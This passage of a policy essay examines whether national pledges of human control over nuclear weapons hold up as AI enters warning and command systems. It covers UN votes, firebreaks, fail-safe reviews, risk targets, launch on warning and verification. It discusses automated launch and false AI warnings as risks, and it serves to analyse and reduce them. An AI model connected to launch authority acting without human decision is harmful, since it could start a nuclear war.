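A missile commander who decides to fire after a day of radio silence is a human in the loop, so the launch would satisfy the Indian wording and the 2024 statement. The American wording hardly applies, since it concerns the president's decisions and the president might not have made one. Of the seven texts in the table, only China's mentions unauthorised action, and it doesn't define which weapons systems are "relevant".

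Britain's promise of political control is stricter than a promise of human control, which a naval officer alone could satisfy. But a prime minister's letter of last resort may tell a submarine captain to use their own judgement. The government could argue that the prime minister exercised political control by writing the letter, even though the captain would choose whether to fire.

Almost all of these promises would be kept even if a president approved retaliation for a nonexistent attack. The word "informing" offers some protection because it implies that people must take part in assessing the warning, but an officer could meet that requirement by looking at a single fused display and accepting it. The promises don't specify how well the officer must be able to check the software.

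Whether Perimeter would comply depends on whether its crew can refuse to fire. If the officers in the bunker are free to judge the situation, Russia could fairly say that human judgement plays a decisive role. If they must fire whenever the preset conditions are met, the last real decision was to switch the system on. Russia's 2026 report also promises strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, which is impossible when those leaders are dead or silent, the situation Perimeter exists for. A version without a crew would fail the American test of a human in the loop for execution. It might still pass the 2024 test, if switching it on counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

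### Votes and talks since 2025

Most other countries want the nuclear powers to go further. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, with or without AI, so a crewless Perimeter would breach it. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that stop AI-equipped command systems from starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies.

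The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS, a research school in Singapore, summarises the objections to the text. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan said the text ignored risks outside command systems. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, calling it a step towards a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S.,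 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

These votes suggest that governments willing to promise human control in their own words are reluctant to let others define it. They are poor evidence that any government wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

Later talks have added little. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At informal UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June, many participants said humans must make nuclear decisions, but most of the discussion was about conventional weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports.

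In November, 128 countries agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the accord would be binding. At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

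### Firebreaks between software and weapons

Some arms control specialists want rules about the equipment itself. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls for "firebreaks", built-in barriers that stop automated steps from leading to nuclear use without human approval. Kimball would physically disconnect AI in warning and launch systems from launch authority, and ban AI from choosing targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear war.

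Physical separation is the most dependable of these measures because engineers can inspect it. If no cable or radio link connects the warning software to the equipment that creates launch orders, a fault in that software can't trigger an order. However, the president may still believe a false warning and give a valid order.

Separation is harder when AI helps with communications, because software that routes launch orders around damaged relays has to handle those orders. Engineers could let it carry encrypted messages without giving it the codes to create them, so that a fault might lose an order but could not forge one. A barrier that blocks unapproved launches might also block an approved one during an attack, which is the always/never dilemma.

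Firebreaks have so far been described mostly in outline. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a list of specific measures. The partners plan to test the measures in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work in those states.

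### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 it argued that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. AI also influences nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review limited to command equipment would miss much of the risk.

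Judging by past failures, reviews can find serious problems. A careful review before 1980 could have revealed that NORAD had no display of the warnings it was sending to other headquarters. In 1968 White House officials caught outdated orders that could have sent American missiles against China in response to a Soviet attack.

AI makes such reviews go out of date faster. A radar may stay much the same for years, but a supplier can replace a language model within months, so a review every five years could describe software that nobody uses any more. Governments could instead require a new check whenever a model or its training data changes, and keep a list of every AI tool whose output reaches nuclear planners. Kimball also wants independent audits. The auditors would need access to secret systems and enough independence to report bad results, and a military that chooses its own auditors may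 not give them both.

### A maximum acceptable probability

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests judging a command system by its results: the risk of an accidental nuclear launch should stay below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, whatever mixture of people and software a country uses. The proposal is modelled on the regulation of nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. A regulator with such a target can let engineers choose how to meet it.

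Governments would agree on a general goal, such as ensuring that AI does not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then express it as a number. To check a particular system, analysts would draw an event tree. The tree starts with a fault, such as software reporting a threat that does not exist, and goes through each barrier that might stop it.

Suppose that the software invents a threat once every ten years, and that a backup system, the operators and the leader each fail to catch one such error in 100. If they fail independently, the yearly risk is

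0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,000,

which is exactly the proposed limit. But suppose that one invented threat in 1,000 fools all three, perhaps because they rely on the same fused data. The risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the limit.

Testing could establish some of these figures. About 300 realistic trials without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that operators fail to recognise fewer than one invented threat in 100. Showing that fewer than one in a million gets past all three barriers would take about three million trials of the whole chain. Measuring the yearly risk directly would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Simulations could test the software millions of times, but they could not do the same for the decisions of a president who believes that missiles are coming.

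Existing forces might fail the test even without AI. Barrett and colleagues' estimates of the chance of an inadvertent American or Russian launch are very uncertain, but even the lowest, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the proposed limit.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. That is a good argument for drawing the event trees, which reveal where several barriers depend on the same equipment, but a weaker one for trusting the final number. A government that wanted more automation could use a favourable estimate to justify it.

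Engineers could run an easier test by feeding the same recorded alarms to a new model and to the software it would replace, then rejecting the new model if it did worse. This would catch frequent errors, but probably not the rare shared fault that matters most in the example.

### The case for and against ending launch on warning

Waiting is the surest way to expose a false warning. In Blair's timeline, the first warheads would explode at most about 13 minutes after an American president's deadline for launching the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, so waiting that long would show whether the attack was real. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation for a similar reason.

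But if the attack is real, a country that waits could lose its silo-based missiles, its leader and its command system. Winnefeld, the former NORAD commander, warns that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. An enemy who expected that confusion might be more willing to strike first. American submarines would survive the attack, but they would still need an order to retaliate.

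Winnefeld proposes a compromise that he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any land-based missiles that survive. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and the president died, the forces would carry out the order. Presidents could still launch immediately when they were certain.

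Letting a president order a delayed response that can be cancelled would probably prevent most mistaken launches. A small risk would remain, because crews would still launch if the president ordered a response to a false warning and then could not cancel it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, because a false warning, a presidential order and the loss of the president or the command system would all have to coincide. He is right if these events have unrelated causes, but a cyberattack might both create the false warning and block the cancellation. One remedy would be to tell crews to hold fire unless they also had evidence of a nuclear explosion, a condition Perimeter reportedly uses.

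Winnefeld says his proposal differs from the Dead Hand because the president would remain in control. That is true only while the president is alive and in contact. After that, people would carry out a decision made hours earlier, without anyone making a new one.

Giving up launch on warning is harder for Russia, whose leader might have almost no time to respond to missiles from a nearby submarine and might not expect to survive them. Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to the policy more firmly despite years of expert debate. A government that gave it up without first securing its communications might delegate more launch authority in case its leaders died while waiting. This would reduce the danger from false warnings but increase the danger that commanders who were cut off would launch on their own. Governments should therefore make their communications survivable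 before they give up the policy.

### Hotlines after a mistake

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's statement gave few details.

A government could use such a channel to say that a missile was launched without authority, or to ask whether a reported launch was a test. But an attacker would also deny attacking, so a denial is more convincing if it includes something the other side can check, such as the missile's expected point of impact or an order grounding the unit that fired it. Reports of further strikes on Oman made Iran's explanation of the Duqm attack less believable.

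Messages between governments also have to reach the people watching the sensors. Norway had notified Russia of its 1995 research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A direct link between warning centres might have solved this problem, but a line between the two presidents would not have. Neither link would help a government reach its own commanders if they were cut off.

### What rivals can verify

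Governments can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't see what role software plays in a launch decision. Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. An inspector who examined a rival's command software would learn how to attack it, so the rival has reason to refuse. Even if the rival hid nothing, a software update could make the findings out of date the next day.

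Other evidence is easier to observe. Intelligence agencies can sometimes see whether submarines are at sea, airborne command posts are flying and missile crews practise launching within minutes. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems, and on their safety measures, to a standing group of government experts. The experts could compare these reports over time and ask about contradictions, but the reports would not prove compliance.

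These safeguards are hard to verify, but that matters less than it would for a treaty that limits warheads. A country that hides extra warheads may gain an advantage over a rival that keeps its promise, while one that secretly connects unreliable software to its launch system mainly increases its own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Each country therefore has reason to keep its sensors independent and its launch codes away from AI, whatever its rivals do.

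A government that suspects a rival of automating its forces to strike faster may want to keep its own option to launch on warning, and giving up that option is harder without proof that the suspicion is wrong. The United States needs such proof less than most countries do, as long as its submarines stay hidden and an order can still reach them after an attack.
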